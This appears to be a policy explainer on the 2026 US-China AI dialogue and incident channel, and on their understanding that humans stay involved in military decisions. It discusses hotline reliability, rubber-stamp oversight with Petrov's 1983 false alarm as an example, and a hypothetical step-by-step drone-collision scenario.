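China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

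| Date | What they agreed | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official statement | Whether AI may supply the warning and the options |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Statements by both governments | Who attends and how often it meets |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | What an incident is and who answers |
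| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communication | Chinese foreign ministry statement | The text, and whether they have signed it |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that involve AI | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary | A written text, and what "major" and "take part" mean |

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the notices would cover and what form they would take. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the governments were establishing the channel, so it was apparently not yet complete. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety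 talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

Both governments had said the dialogue would meet again by the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no clear public record that the dialogue met separately that month.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent's account. He told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese report of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no rule for military operations.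 Washington had not published its own account by 20 November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A general who orders an operation but lets software choose every target could claim to comply. The understanding is still useful because either president can now quote it to the other, but a short text published by both governments would be much more useful.

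### Unanswered calls, rubber stamps and cover for arming

A hotline helps only if someone answers it. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach the right Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials may need permission from above before they speak, or may fear that answering quickly would look like accepting American behaviour.

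If rivals usually answer each other after an incident, a failure to answer is also evidence about what happened. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an incident was deliberate. It expects its rival to answer 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 30 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. If the rival doesn't answer, the government should raise its estimate that the incident was deliberate to 75 per cent.

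- If the rival answers, the chance that the incident was deliberate falls to 12.5 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.72).
- If it does not answer, the chance rises to 75 per cent (0.21 ÷ 0.28).

A reliable crisis hotline reassures people, so they are alarmed when it fails. Governments can reduce the danger by letting duty officers exchange basic facts without political approval and by keeping a second channel open through their embassies.

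A person who approves whatever the software proposes adds little safety. Catching the software's mistakes takes time, other evidence and permission to say no. Stanislav Petrov had some of each in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, saw that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and reported a false alarm. His case is a good argument for human control, but another officer on duty that night might have believed the warning.

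Critics also fear that talks will give governments cover to keep arming. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) acknowledges that the new dialogue and channel restrain neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But two countries that will arm anyway are safer if they can explain an accident. The talks do harm if they lead a government to lower its guard or treat them as a substitute for limits. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia said its troops in Belarus were there for an exercise, so a neighbour should never rely on a notice alone.

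### A drone collision, step by step

Suppose surveillance drones from countries A and B collide at 02:10 over a strait that both countries claim, and both drones fall into the sea. Neither government intended the collision. The two governments have already agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents and on requiring human approval for any attack.

1. *02:10, first alert.* A's screens show that it has lost a drone. Its software gives a 70 per cent chance of a hostile attack, because B's drone turned towards A's just before the signal stopped, and proposes sending armed drones.
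2. *02:14, human check.* The duty officer asks for the original tracks instead of the summary, and sees that A's own drone had turned too. She keeps the armed drones on the ground and puts short-range air defences on alert, which protects her forces without threatening B's.
3. *02:20, first message.* She sends B a standard form with the time, the position and the type of drone. It says that the drone was unarmed and that A plans no further movements. It doesn't blame anyone.
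4. *02:35, reply.* B's duty officer confirms that B has lost a drone as well. Both sides order their other uncrewed craft to stay 20 kilometres away for 12 hours.
5. *04:00, recovery.* Each country wants its wreckage back, partly because of the secrets inside. Each announces the route of one unarmed ship and promises to return anything that belongs to the other.
6. *08:00, public statements.* Both governments publish the same basic facts, before rumours make it harder for either to back down.
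7. *The following weeks, repair.* Engineers compare the last two minutes of the tracks without exchanging any software. They find that A's drone turned right and B's turned left, which took them to the same side. Both countries reprogram their drones to turn right.

If B had not replied by 02:40, A would have repeated the message through its embassy and over open radio, and kept its armed drones on the ground while it looked for other evidence. If drones kept colliding in the same place after the repair, A would have good reason to suspect B of causing the collisions deliberately. It could then present the tracks from each collision as evidence at the next meeting of the two armed forces.
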